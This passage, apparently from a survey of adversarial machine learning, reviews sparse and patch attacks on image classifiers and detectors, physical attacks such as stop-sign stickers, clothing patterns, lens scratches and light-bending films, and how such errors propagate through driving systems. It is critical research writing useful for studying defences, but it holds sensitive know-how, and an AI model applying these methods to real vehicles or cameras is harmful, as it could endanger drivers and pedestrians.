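A slower schedule solves this case. Suppose the attacker first cuts from four pixels to three, and the loss with three pixels is again the sum of the working parts. Pixels 3 and 4 now score 9.67 each, pixel 1 scores 8.50 and pixel 2 scores 8.17, so the attacker removes pixel 2. Among the remaining three, pixels 3 and 4 score 5.75 each and pixel 1 scores 4, so the attacker keeps pixels 3 and 4, which are the best pair. Partners are more likely to appear together in a mask that keeps most of the pixels. Nemcovsky and colleagues also assume that each cut is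 small, although most cuts in their schedule remove half of the pixels.

They also assume that the loss depends mainly on individually important pixels, and less on groups of pixels that work only together. They concede that no schedule can guarantee that this holds, because whether it does depends on the task.

### How noisy the scores are

Real images have far too many possible masks to try them all, and 1,000 sampled masks give little information about 50,176 pixels. A pixel's score depends on its own contribution, plus noise from the other pixels that happened to share its masks. If contributions add, and *n* pixels are scored using *M* random masks, this noise is about √(*n*/*M*) times as large as the real differences between pixels. The correlation between the scores and the true contributions is then roughly 1/√(1 + *n*/*M*).

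For *M* = 1,000, that gives a correlation of 0.14 at the first cut, 0.70 with 1,024 pixels left, and 0.89 at the last cut, from 256 pixels to 224. The early cuts are therefore close to random, and the scores become informative only over the last few cuts.

PGDTrim succeeds anyway, so an image probably contains many different sets of pixels that are good enough, and losing some strong pixels early does little harm. The repeated colour optimisation may instead account for most of its success. Nemcovsky and colleagues did not test a version that removes pixels at random, which would have distinguished between the two explanations.

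### Keeping whole patches

The patch version, PGDTrimKernel, changes the cut and builds each random mask from whole patches. For example, to cut to 1,024 pixels with 4 × 4 patches, the attack draws masks of 64 patches and records the losses. A pixel's score is still the average loss over the masks that covered it. Dividing by the number of those masks matters more here than with individual pixels, because a corner pixel fits into only one 4 × 4 patch position, while a pixel in the middle of the image fits into 16.

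The attack then chooses patches one at a time. It adds up the scores inside every patch-sized window, takes the window with the highest total, sets the scores inside it to zero, and repeats. Without the zeroing, the second choice would usually be the same window shifted by one pixel. Patches can still overlap, but only when the newly covered pixels have a higher total score than any separate window.

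The pseudocode in the paper repeats this choice once for every pixel in the target size, which would select far too many patches. Staying within the budget requires the number of choices to be the target size divided by the area of a patch.

Choosing patch positions greedily can give a worse layout than choosing them all together. For example, suppose a strip of four pixels has scores 3, 4, 4 and 3, and the attack places two patches, each two pixels long. A greedy attack covers the middle two pixels first because they have the highest total, 8. The remaining scores are 3, 0, 0 and 3, so the second patch can add only 3, for a total of 11. Two patches side by side would have covered all four pixels, for a total of 14.

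For problems of this type, a standard theorem guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least 75% of the best total score with two patches and at least 63% with any number. But the guarantee applies only to the total score, not to the model's loss. Every score includes the average effect of the other pixels, so even a poor layout can have a high total. In the additive four-pixel example, the worst pair has 60% of the best pair's total score but only a seventh of its loss.

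A new patch can also include pixels that an earlier cut removed, because in the pseudocode a position stays available as long as its window contains at least one marked pixel. The free-pixel version can recover removed pixels only by restarting.

### What PGDTrim achieved

On an undefended ResNet-50, PGDTrim with free pixels reached an ASR of 100% at every tested budget from 128 pixels up. With 2 × 2 patches, the rate fell to about that of GreedyFool, an older attack that uses free pixels. With 4 × 4 patches, it was lower still. Nemcovsky and colleagues do not say whether images that the model had already misclassified count as successes. This could affect the lower rates but not the 100% results.

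The defended ResNet-50 was harder to fool. The free-pixel attack needed the full 224 pixels to reach 100% success on it, and 2 × 2 patches again did about as well as GreedyFool. The researchers tested only free pixels on two newer classifiers, the transformer Swin-B and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B.

The three versions rank as expected from their definitions, since four 2 × 2 patches can tile any 4 × 4 patch. The ranking does not show how close any of the three searches came to the best attack.

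Trimming a perturbation to small patches can change which error it causes. In one example, Nemcovsky and colleagues trimmed a perturbation of a photograph of a harvestman, a relative of spiders, to 2 × 2 patches. The model labelled the image "fountain" when every pixel could change and when 32,768 could, then "bubble" at 8,192 pixels and "beetle" at 224.

PGDTrim beat GreedyFool, SparseFool, PGD0 and the homotopy attack by Zhu and colleagues. However, Nemcovsky and colleagues did not compare it with Sparse-RS or Sparse-PGD, the two attacks that make up the usual test for free pixels, which is a major omission. Sparse-RS had already fooled nearly all images on an undefended ResNet-50 with only 50 pixels and no gradients, so PGDTrim's 100% at 128 pixels is less exceptional than it looks beside the older methods. Three of the four attacks it beat minimise the number of pixels for each image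 instead of working to a fixed budget. The researchers ran all four with default settings and did not give them the same computing time as PGDTrim, which had 11 restarts.

Patch size also limits the attack on machines with cameras. For the 60-degree camera in the earlier example, a 4 × 4-pixel patch at 10 metres is a sticker about 20 centimetres across. The attack needs 14 of these stickers, each lined up with the pixel grid and computed for one particular image. Nemcovsky and colleagues did not print any patches or vary the angle, distance or light.

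The researchers argue that PGDTrim suits real-world attacks because its trimming does not require gradients. Steps 3 to 5 need only the losses, so an attacker could score patches by the final output of a long processing chain, even if one part of that chain has no usable gradient. But the PGD steps in between still need gradients, so PGDTrim remains a white-box attack on the models the researchers tested. An attacker could also average the loss over many views, as in expectation over transformation, but with ten views for each mask, the scoring alone would take 10,000 runs per cut.

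### Scoring positions with Sparse-PGD

Sparse-PGD, by contrast, never uses more than the final number of patches, but changes which ones it uses during optimisation. In the free-pixel version, each pixel has a score, and the *k* pixels with the highest scores form the mask. For patches, Zhong and Liu score each possible patch position. A 10 × 10 patch has 215 × 215 possible positions in a 224 × 224 image, so there are 46,225 scores, and an attack with two patches uses the positions with the two highest.

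The attack then has to turn chosen positions into a mask over pixels. It uses a transposed convolution, an operation that stamps a small pattern onto a larger grid wherever the input contains a 1. Here two 2 × 2 patches in a 4 × 4 image partly overlap:

```
Positions      After stamping      After clipping
1 0 0          1 1 0 0             1 1 0 0
0 1 0          1 2 1 0             1 1 1 0
0 0 0          0 1 1 0             0 1 1 0
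               0 0 0 0             0 0 0 0
```

The pixel that both patches cover gets a value of 2, which clipping reduces to 1. The same method can place stamps that aren't square, such as a heart, a star or a letter.

To update the scores, Sparse-PGD runs this operation in reverse. It uses the slope of the loss to estimate how much the loss would rise if each pixel were in the mask, then adds up these estimates inside every patch-sized window. It ignores the clipping, which has no useful slope. Both attacks evaluate a patch by a sum over its pixels. PGDTrim sums losses that it measured by running the model, while Sparse-PGD sums slope-based estimates, which take much less computing but can be inaccurate when a pixel changes by a large amount. However, Sparse-PGD can abandon a patch at one step and return to it later.

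Zhong and Liu compared their attack with Rao and colleagues' attack, which moves a patch to neighbouring positions, and with their own extension of Sparse-RS to other patch shapes. The table gives robust accuracy against two 3 × 3 patches on CIFAR-10 and two 10 × 10 patches on ImageNet-100.

| Model | Clean | Sparse-RS | Rao and colleagues | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
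| CIFAR-10, undefended | 93.9% | 6.7% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against the attack by Rao and colleagues | 92.8% | 75.6% | 66.4% | 47.4% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD patches | 87.9% | 77.5% | 81.4% | 72.8% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet-100, undefended | 83.0% | 13.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet-100, trained against Sparse-PGD patches | 81.6% | 64.0% | 62.8% | 35.8% | 73.2% |

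On the undefended ImageNet-100 classifier, moving patches to neighbouring positions worked as well as Sparse-PGD, but Sparse-PGD was stronger on defended models. The second row is the most informative because that model had trained against the neighbouring-position attack. That attack left it with 66.4% accuracy, while Sparse-PGD reduced it to 47.4%.

In every row of the table, the projected version of Sparse-PGD was the strongest patch attack or tied for strongest. With free pixels, by contrast, Sparse-RS was much stronger than Sparse-PGD on models trained against Sparse-PGD's own free-pixel attacks. The results probably differ because two patches can be arranged in far fewer ways than 200 scattered pixels, so success depends more on choosing the colours, where gradients help most.

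Patch shape matters more when the attacker must also keep the changes faint. Zhong and Liu placed a watermark shaped like the letter "A", 60 pixels high and wide, on images for an undefended ImageNet-100 classifier. Accuracy fell to 2.0% even though each colour value changed by at most 8/255. A circle 18 pixels across, which covers 208 pixels compared with the letter's 1,747, reduced accuracy to 44.2% under the same limit and to 8.8% when the limit was raised to 64/255.

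### Whether splitting one patch into two helps

Two patches did almost no better than one of nearly the same total area in one fairly direct comparison from Zhong and Liu's results, even though two patches can cover two important regions. Their ImageNet-100 classifier trained against free-pixel attacks kept 10.0% accuracy under two 10 × 10 patches, and 10.2% under the strongest attack with a single 14 × 14 patch. The difference is one image out of the 500 tested.

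Two 10 × 10 squares cannot cover a 14 × 14 one, so neither attacker can copy the other, and theory does not predict which attack will be stronger. In the PGDTrim experiments, the gain from smaller pieces came from a much finer division, into dozens of patches a few pixels wide, which are also the hardest to print and place. For the larger patches that matter outside the laboratory, there is little evidence so far that searching jointly over several positions is worth the extra computation.

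### Penalties that make changes cluster

An older family of attacks lets patches form by themselves. It divides the image into groups of neighbouring pixels and adds a penalty for every group that the attack uses:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) − τ · Σ ‖δ_G‖₂, summed over all groups G.

Here δ_G is the part of the perturbation inside group G, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the L2 norm in this formula is not squared, the penalty sets weak groups to exactly zero. It is commonly applied by multiplying each group by 1 − *t*/‖δ_G‖₂ after every gradient step, or by zero if that number is negative, where *t* is τ times the step size. With *t* = 0.2, a group of four values of 0.5 has a norm of 1, so its values shrink to 0.4. A group of four values of 0.05 has a norm of 0.1, so its values become zero. A squared penalty would shrink both groups by the same proportion and never remove either.

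StrAttack, which Xu, Liu and colleagues published in 2018, slides a window over the image and treats each window as a group of pixels. Windows can overlap, so a pixel may belong to several groups whose penalties conflict. StrAttack therefore gives the overlapping groups separate copies of the perturbation and gradually forces the copies to match.

Nakka and Salzmann used a similar penalty in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2020). Segmentation networks label every pixel, and they often use an object's surroundings to classify it. The attack exploits this by changing parts of the background so that the network mislabels objects elsewhere in the picture. The penalty selects which background regions to change.

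GSE, by Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2023), works without fixed groups. It first penalises changes to individual pixels, then lowers the penalty near pixels that have already changed, so new changes tend to gather around old ones. Once regions have formed, a second phase optimises the colours inside them. ATOS, by Heshmati and colleagues, replaces the penalty with a smooth function that approximately counts the changed groups, much as σ-zero does for single values. *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training* (2024) uses group sparsity to create perturbations meant to also fool models other than the one the attacker trained on.

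These methods all choose positions and contents together, and can change several regions at once. However, the attacker cannot directly specify, for example, fourteen 4 × 4 patches, because the strength of the penalty determines how many regions are changed, and their outlines can be irregular where groups merge. The L2 penalty also discourages strong colours, whereas a printed patch can use any colour without penalty. Group penalties are therefore useful for finding which regions a model depends on, but awkward for designing a set number of stickers.

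### Who solved the joint problem first

StrAttack optimised the positions and perturbations of several groups of pixels simultaneously six years before PGDTrim, although without control over the number and shape of the regions. Nemcovsky and colleagues' description of PGDTrim as the first method to do this for several patches is therefore wrong if taken literally. PatchAttack, by Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), is a closer precedent. It uses reinforcement learning to choose the positions and textures of patches, and it needs only the model's outputs. Croce and colleagues point out that it allows several patches on an image, although they ran it with one. The PGDTrim paper cites neither StrAttack nor PatchAttack.

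PatchAttack cannot choose colours freely, because it fills its patches from a collection of ready-made textures. This makes the search small enough for an attacker without access to gradients, but it rules out most possible patches. PGDTrim, by contrast, can set every pixel in every patch to any colour.

Which method came first is much less clear with Sparse-PGD, which also chooses a fixed number of patches of a fixed shape and colours them freely.

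| Work | Date | Several regions or patches |
|---|---|---|
| StrAttack | 2018 | Yes, number and outline not fixed |
| PatchAttack | 2020 | Yes, with ready-made textures |
| GSE | 2023 | Yes, number and outline not fixed |
| Sparse-PGD, first version | May 2024 | No, free pixels only |
| PGDTrim | 25 November 2024 | Yes, freely coloured, number and shape fixed |
| Sparse-PGD, journal version | Received November 2024, accepted November 2025 | Yes, freely coloured, number and shape fixed |

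The May 2024 date is for the original Sparse-PGD preprint. The conference version, *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* (2024), covers only perturbations with an L0 limit. The journal version added patches, and the journal received that manuscript in the same month that Nemcovsky and colleagues posted theirs. The journal does not give the day it received the manuscript, and Zhong and Liu revised it in September 2025, so the dates alone cannot establish which group had a working patch attack first.

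Zhong and Liu make a similar mistake when they write that existing attacks can generate only a single patch. PatchAttack is a counterexample here too. Neither group tested the other's attack, so trimming and scored positions have not been compared on the same images to see which finds better patches.

PGDTrim can reasonably be called the first public white-box attack that takes a fixed number of patches of a fixed shape and optimises their positions and all their colours together. This is a narrower claim than the one in the paper, and the attack has so far been shown only in digital images.

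## From pixels to printed objects

A digital attack sets pixel values directly in the image that the model receives. With a printed pattern, the printer, the light at the scene, and the camera's lens, sensor and software each alter the pattern before it reaches the model.

Print has a narrower range of brightness than a screen, since printed black still reflects some light and white paper absorbs some. Sun and shade change how every colour appears. At a distance, neighbouring parts of the pattern merge into one pixel. Seen from an angle, the patch looks narrower, shrinking to half its width at 60 degrees from head-on and to 17% at 80 degrees. Movement also blurs the patch. If the 60-degree, 224-pixel camera from the earlier example turns at 30 degrees per second with its shutter open for 20 milliseconds, each point in the scene smears over about two pixels. People, poles and other vehicles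 may hide part of the patch. The camera then fills in missing colour values, sharpens edges, reduces noise and often compresses the picture.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe two more limits on physical attacks. A change can be too faint for the camera to register, and an attacker who can reach a road sign still can't control the background behind it.

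To keep their patterns within the range of a printer, Eykholt and colleagues use a non-printability score, which Sharif and colleagues had devised for printed glasses:

NPS = Σ over colours *p* in the pattern of ( Π over printable colours *q* of |*p* − *q*| ).

If a printer could produce only two greys, 0.1 and 0.9, a pattern colour of 0.5 would score 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, a colour of 0.2 would score 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and a colour of 0.1 would score zero. The attacker sums the scores and adds the total to the loss, which pushes the pattern towards colours the printer can produce. Each distinct colour is counted once, so a colour in a single pixel adds as much to the total as the same colour spread over half the sticker.

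### Expectation over transformation

Most of the other changes are unpredictable, so the attacker optimises for their average effect. Brown and colleagues did this for their toaster sticker with random positions, angles and sizes. The general method comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who gave expectation over transformation (EOT) its name and its formula:

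maximise over *x*′: E[ log P(target label | *t*(*x*′)) ] − λ · E[ d(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*)) ], with *t* drawn from T.

Here *x* is the original image or surface pattern, *x*′ is the attacker's version, and T is a distribution of viewing conditions. E is the average over that distribution, d measures how different the two versions look, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. An attacker who doesn't mind a conspicuous patch can set λ to zero.

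For a solid object, *t* is a computer rendering. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel of a simple rendering is a weighted sum of the colors of points on the object's surface, plus a constant, so *t*(*x*) = M*x* + *b*. The matrix M holds the weights, and *b* is the background. To find how to change the surface, the attacker computes the gradient with respect to the image pixels and multiplies it by the transpose of M, which passes each pixel's gradient back to the surface points that contributed to it.

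A made-up patch of two squares, with grey values *a* and *b*, illustrates one step. A nearby camera records each square as one pixel, and the model's score for the attacker's label is 3*a* − *b*. A distant camera records a single pixel with the average grey value, and the score is four times that average, or 2*a* + 2*b*. The scores stand in for the log-probability, and λ is zero.

1. Draw two views, one near and one far, and render the patch with both squares at 0.5. The scores are 1.0 and 2.0.
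2. Compute the slopes at the image pixels. They are 3 and −1 in the near view and 4 in the far view.
3. Carry the slopes back to the patch. The near view gives (3, −1). In the far view each square supplies half the pixel, which gives (2, 2).
4. Average them to get (2.5, 0.5).
5. Move each square by 0.1 in the direction of its slope's sign and clip to the valid range. Both squares become 0.6.

| Patch | Near score | Far score | Average |
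|---|---|---|---|
| Start, (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Step for the near view alone, (0.6, 0.4) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| EOT step, (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The EOT step trades some of the gain at close range for a gain at a distance. Athalye and colleagues averaged across 40 renderings at each step. Rendering was slow, so they reused up to 32 of them from the previous step.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports tests on a 3D-printed turtle and a 3D-printed baseball, each photographed 100 times from many viewpoints. An ImageNet classifier labelled the turtle "rifle", the attack's target, in 82% of photographs and correctly in 2%. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59% and correctly in 10%. For these prints, the transformations used to optimise the attack also included camera noise, changes in lighting and, because colour accuracy varied from one print to the next,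 random errors in each colour channel.

Across 200 simulated object textures, the mean rate of the target label was 83.4%, but the standard deviation was 21.7 points, so some textures failed much more often than the average. Athalye and colleagues also found that widening T, the range of conditions the attack must work under, generally requires a larger change to the object.

### Stickers on a stop sign

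Eykholt and colleagues thought that purely synthetic transformations might miss subtle physical effects. They therefore combined photographs of real signs, taken at different distances and angles and in different light, with synthetic crops and brightness changes. Their attack solves

minimise over δ: λ‖B ⊙ δ‖ + NPS + average over photographs *x*ᵢ of L(θ, *x*ᵢ + Tᵢ(B ⊙ δ), target label).

The mask B confines the perturbation to the sign, and Tᵢ rotates and scales the perturbation to match the sign in photograph *i*.

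The researchers noticed that the position of the mask affected the attack, so they chose it before computing the final perturbation. They first let the whole surface of the sign change under an L1 penalty, which tends to concentrate changes where the classifier is most sensitive. They then used their own judgement to place a mask over those regions, and computed the perturbation again with an L2 penalty. They also shaped the mask to look like graffiti.

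Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier label it "Speed Limit 45" in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Against a second classifier, stickers succeeded in 80% of the stationary conditions and 87.5% of the video frames. Neighbouring frames from the same drive look much alike, so the video results rest on far fewer independent trials than there were frames.

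Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers, which were small networks that received pictures already cropped to the sign. A vehicle's detector, by contrast, has to find the sign in a whole scene. The title of a 2017 reply states its finding: *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Eykholt and colleagues answered that detectors were outside the scope of their study, and extended the method to YOLO, a detector, in separate work.

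### Places the attacker can reach and the camera can see

An attacker placing a patch on a sign searches a flat surface a few dozen centimetres across. In a room or a vehicle, the patch could go on walls, floors or objects at different depths, and many of these surfaces are hidden from the camera or nearly edge-on to it, so a pair of pixel coordinates is no longer enough to specify the location.

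Nder and Hedna (2025), in *Feasibility of Simulated Adversarial Patch Attacks on Cargo Occupancy Estimation Systems*, attack a classifier that decides whether a 53-foot cargo trailer is empty, half full or full. To place the patch, they trace rays from the camera into each simulated trailer and record where the rays meet a surface. They discard surfaces that are too small or too oblique, pick one of the remaining points at random, and attach a flat patch there. A renderer then produces the image, including shadows and reflected light, and passes the gradient back to the patch's colours.

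The researchers sample a new location for the patch at each step rather than optimising one. This makes the patch work across many locations, just as EOT makes it work across many views. If the rays are evenly spaced, surfaces that fill more of the image receive more patches.

They built 5,910 scenes and compared this method with one that pastes the patch onto a finished image. The pasted patch has the right perspective, but no shadows fall on it and no objects appear in front of it. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of images that the model gives the attacker's chosen label.

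| Goal | Optimised by pasting | Optimised in the 3D scene |
|---|---|---|
| Make an empty trailer look full | 26.5% | 84.9% |
| Make a full trailer look empty | 10.1% | 30.3% |

Adding evidence of cargo was much easier than removing it, presumably because most of the real cargo stays visible around the patch. The threefold advantage of 3D optimisation is harder to interpret because Nder and Hedna do not say whether they tested both kinds of patch in the same rendered scenes. They also did not print any of the patches.

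### Detectors the attacker has not seen

An attacker who prints a patch for passing vehicles usually doesn't know which detector they run. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvAD, which optimises one patch against two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The patch is then tested on a third, SSD. Training places the patch at the centre of each detected object and varies its angle, colour and scale. It also blanks out a random square of the patch, so that the effect doesn't depend on one small area, and penalises total variation, a measure of the differences between neighbouring pixels.

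Each detector's loss has a weight that changes during training. The update subtracts a multiple of the loss from the weight, so a detector that is harder to fool has less influence. This keeps such a detector from dominating the search, but without the update the attack was only 0.1 to 0.4 points weaker on the three detectors.

Zhu and colleagues measure mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 for how completely and accurately a detector finds objects. A lower score means a stronger attack. They also trained patches on the other pairs of detectors, so that each detector was the unseen one once. The table compares those results, on the COCO photograph collection, with results for a plain grey patch and for AdvPatch, an older attack that Zhu and colleagues trained only on YOLOv5.

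| Detector tested | Grey patch | AdvPatch | AdvAD, trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 56.9 | 37.5 | 32.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.0 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| YOLOv5 | 58.9 | 25.2 (its training model) | 28.2 |

The grey patch is the control that PatchMap lacked. It hides as much of each object as the optimised patch does, so the difference of 13 to 31 points comes from the pattern. AdvAD transfers better than AdvPatch to SSD but no better to Faster R-CNN, so its main result depends partly on which detector the researchers left out.

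They also photographed printed patches outdoors and indoors and describe the success rates as high, but they give only example pictures, not figures, so the evidence for transfer comes from digital tests.

### A pattern on a walking person

A pattern printed on clothing folds, turns away from the camera and disappears behind parked cars as the wearer moves, and a detector that misses the wearer in most frames may still find them in the next one. In *MotionPatch*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) try to include all of this in the optimisation. Their pattern is a universal texture that covers the torso, sleeves and trousers, so it is much larger than the patches in most classifier tests.

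The program rebuilds scenes from recorded drives in the Waymo Open Dataset as clouds of small coloured blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, which can produce the view from a vehicle's cameras at any moment. It inserts 14 digital pedestrians into 70 such scenes, where they follow hand-drawn paths and move using recorded human motion. At each pixel, the program compares the pedestrian's depth with the scene's and shows whichever is nearer, so a parked car hides the legs of someone behind it. It also estimates the light at the pedestrian's position, including light from nearby lamps at night.

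The loss is the detector's confidence that the person is there, plus a penalty for uneven confidence over time. If the confidence in four successive frames is 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, the differences between neighbouring frames are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the penalty is their average, 0.33. The optimiser could also reduce the penalty by raising the low values, which would help the detector. To prevent that, Wang and colleagues treat the lower value in each pair as a constant, so the penalty can only push the higher value down.

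On new Waymo scenes, the full method reached an ASR of 85.0% against YOLOv5. Removing one component at a time gave these results:

| Removed component | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| Penalty for uneven results | 74.5% |
| Scene lighting | 71.2% |
| Reconstructed 3D scene | 62.1% |
| Pedestrian motion | 59.8% |

Motion and scene geometry mattered most, as in the trailer study. MotionPatch averaged 72.9% across three driving datasets and three detectors, compared with 43.6% for the best earlier method, a fabric pattern built to withstand motion blur. The comparison favours MotionPatch, though, because Wang and colleagues optimised their pattern in the same kind of rendered scene they used for testing. They kept the test scenes separate but do not report reserving any of the 14 pedestrians for testing.

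They also tested a pattern made for YOLOv5 on 15 other models. Its ASR was 79.3% on YOLOv8 and 36.5% on the transformer RT-DETR. On four detectors that take a text query, its ASR averaged 29.2%, with a high of 39.8%. The figures for Faster R-CNN (69.0%) and Deformable DETR (79.9%) match to two decimals those in the comparison where the attacker had full access to these detectors. Either one pair is a mistake or both come from the same pattern, so they can't be used to measure how much less effective the attack is when transferred.

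In the physical test, a person wearing the pattern walked past a camera. YOLOv5 detected the person in 7.5% of frames by day and 25.4% at night. With the best competing pattern, it detected the person in 55.7% of frames at night. With AdvReal, which also uses 3D rendering but pastes its pedestrians onto background images, the figures were 94.1% by day and 80.3% at night. The pattern's results are strong for a moving, partly hidden target, but the attacker had optimised it against YOLOv5, and the physical test did not measure whether it transfers to other detectors.

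### Patches on the sensor itself

An attacker can also put a sticker with the pattern on the camera, without touching any sign or person. But this requires access to the vehicle, and each sticker affects only one camera.

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker for a camera lens that fools a classifier while remaining inconspicuous to someone viewing the camera's images. Zolfi and colleagues applied the idea to object detectors in 2021, using a translucent sticker meant to hide one class of object and leave the others detectable. This is harder than hiding everything, because the same blotches lie over all the objects in the scene.

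In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue that a sticker is visible in every frame and has no innocent explanation once found. They instead use a small scratch on the lens or its cover. The scratch has little effect until a bright, compact light such as a headlight shines through it and creates a streak across the image. The streak moves with the headlights, so it can follow the vehicle whose distance the attacker wants to falsify. Because the scratch can't be adjusted later, the attacker chooses its geometry by querying a surrogate model on a series of frames. In digital tests, models that estimate depth from one camera placed vehicles up to 32% too close or 36% too far away. These maximum errors depend on a suitable light being in the right part of the image.

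The perspective-shift attack needs no pattern. Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich covered cameras and lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light) with a film that bends light by a fixed angle. According to the abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), a 20-degree shift seriously disrupted lane detection and lidar-based estimates of the vehicle's own motion, both in the laboratory and on a research vehicle, and could send a vehicle into the opposite lane. Object detectors' confidence scores stayed almost the same, although the objects were in the wrong place. At 10 metres, a 20-degree shift moves an object 3.6 metres sideways, roughly the width of a lane.

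Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to tape the film over the sensor, but that both sensors are within reach from outside the car. The film is a patch only in the everyday sense. It moves nearly every pixel and adds no chosen colours, so results about L0 budgets or patch areas don't apply to it.

### The patterned Toyota

In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, a security researcher, and the video producer Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a roadside camera made by Flock, whose systems read licence plates. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes Swearingen's claim to have "proved it was effective". The article gives no success rate, number of passes or comparison with the same car without the pattern.

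Most of the work behind the pattern was digital. A reinforcement learning model generates a pattern, tests it against detection software and adjusts it whenever the software still recognises the object. Swearingen reports running about 31 million tests and finding patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detection models he tried. These tests did not include the camera's complete system, which has its own optics, image processing and settings. Swearingen also has a commercial interest, since his project sells clothing with these patterns through crowdfunding, according to Fast Company Middle East (2026). The drive was a demonstration, and its result has not yet been measured.

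### Why scattered pixels rarely survive

The matrix M in the EOT formula describes what happens to a single dot. If a dot exactly one camera pixel wide lies half a pixel off the sensor grid in both directions, it spreads over four pixels and changes each by a quarter of the intended amount. A 10 × 10-pixel patch with the same offset still covers 81 pixels completely, and only its edge fades. A dot also weakens sooner than a patch as distance increases.

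Fine detail inside a patch fades in the same way, which is one reason AdvAD and MotionPatch both penalise differences between neighbouring pixels.

The camera's processing also tends to distort or remove isolated dots. Most colour cameras measure only one of red, green and blue at each pixel and estimate the other two from its neighbours, so they can't record an arbitrary colour in one pixel. Noise reduction suppresses lone pixels that differ from their surroundings. A simple version, the median filter, replaces each value with the middle value of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. It erases a single dot but removes only the four corner pixels of a uniform 10 × 10 square.

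A sparse attacker can choose pixels anywhere in the image, including the sky, the road and other people's cars. A stop sign that fills 50 × 50 pixels of a 224 × 224 image covers about 5% of it, so only two or three of 50 evenly scattered pixels would fall on the sign.

Electronic displays remove some of these obstacles because the attacker controls each dot precisely. At the same USENIX meeting, Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues presented an attack that misled licence plate readers, including in real-world conditions, by altering less than 6.2% of a digital plate's area. But if the plate fills 100 × 50 camera pixels, 6.2% is still 310 pixels.

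An attacker can print larger dots, but a dot that must cover 3 × 3 pixels at 30 metres covers about 9 × 9 at 10 metres. As the camera approaches, 50 such dots grow from a total of 450 pixels to about 4,050, and are then effectively 50 patches.

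## Road vehicles: from a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

A patch that fools a detector in one video frame may have no effect on where a vehicle goes. Many driving systems process camera images in stages. A detector finds objects in each frame, and a tracker links the detections across frames, so that a stop sign detected in several frames counts as one sign. A planner chooses a path and speed based on the tracked objects, and a controller turns this plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. As the vehicle moves, the camera's view changes and the stages repeat, which engineers call a closed loop.

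To make a car run a stop sign, an attacker must cause an error that persists through all of these stages. The detector must miss the sign in enough frames that the tracker either never registers it or drops it, and the tracker must still have no record of the sign when the car reaches the last point at which it could stop.

### Counting the frames

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how often stop-sign attacks get through this chain. Their settings supply most of the numbers for a worked example in which a car drives at a constant speed towards a stop sign beside the stop line.

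| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 15.6 m/s (35 mph) | Highest speed in the study |
| Camera | 20 frames per second | Study |
| Braking | 6.0 m/s² | Harder of two rates in the study |
| Tracker | Starts a track after 4 detections in a row, drops it after 6 misses in a row | Settings of Apollo, Baidu's driving software |
| First view of the sign | 40 m | Assumed |
| Distance travelled per frame | 0.78 m | Calculated |
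| Braking distance | 20.4 m | Calculated: speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate |

The example also assumes that the car reacts at once and brakes as late as it can. Between 40 m and 20.4 m, the camera records 25 frames. Four detections in a row anywhere in that stretch start a track, and the car can stop. To remove the track, the attacker must cause six misses in a row, during which the car travels 4.7 m.

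The frames just before the braking point matter most. The FTE attack made the detector YOLOv5 miss a printed stop sign in 96% of frames at 30 to 35 m, 52% at 25 to 30 m, and 12% at 20 to 25 m. If each frame's result is independent, the car has about a 17% chance of reaching the braking point without a track of the sign. A redesigned version of the attack raised the miss rate to 99.7% at 25 to 30 m and 93% at 20 to 25 m. The tracker then almost never gets the four detections in a row that it needs, so the car drives past the sign without stopping.

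### Stop-sign attacks in a full driving system

Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three earlier attacks, including a version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers adapted for detectors. They filmed the signs from the driving lane at distances from 45 m down to 4 m and measured how often four detectors found them in each stretch of road. In a driving simulator, they then deleted the sign from the detector's output as often as the detectors had missed it in those measurements. A tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers drove the simulated car.

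The researchers tested five pairs of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed, and the car never ran the stop sign. They counted only cases in which the car stopped for an unaltered sign. In their later results, this excludes YOLOv2 above 25 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph.

The attacks looked much stronger when measured on the detector alone. The most successful one made YOLOv2 miss the sign 71.2% of the time, averaged over nine stretches of road. But YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time by the same average, and never detected it beyond 20 m, so the patch added only about five percentage points to the miss rate.

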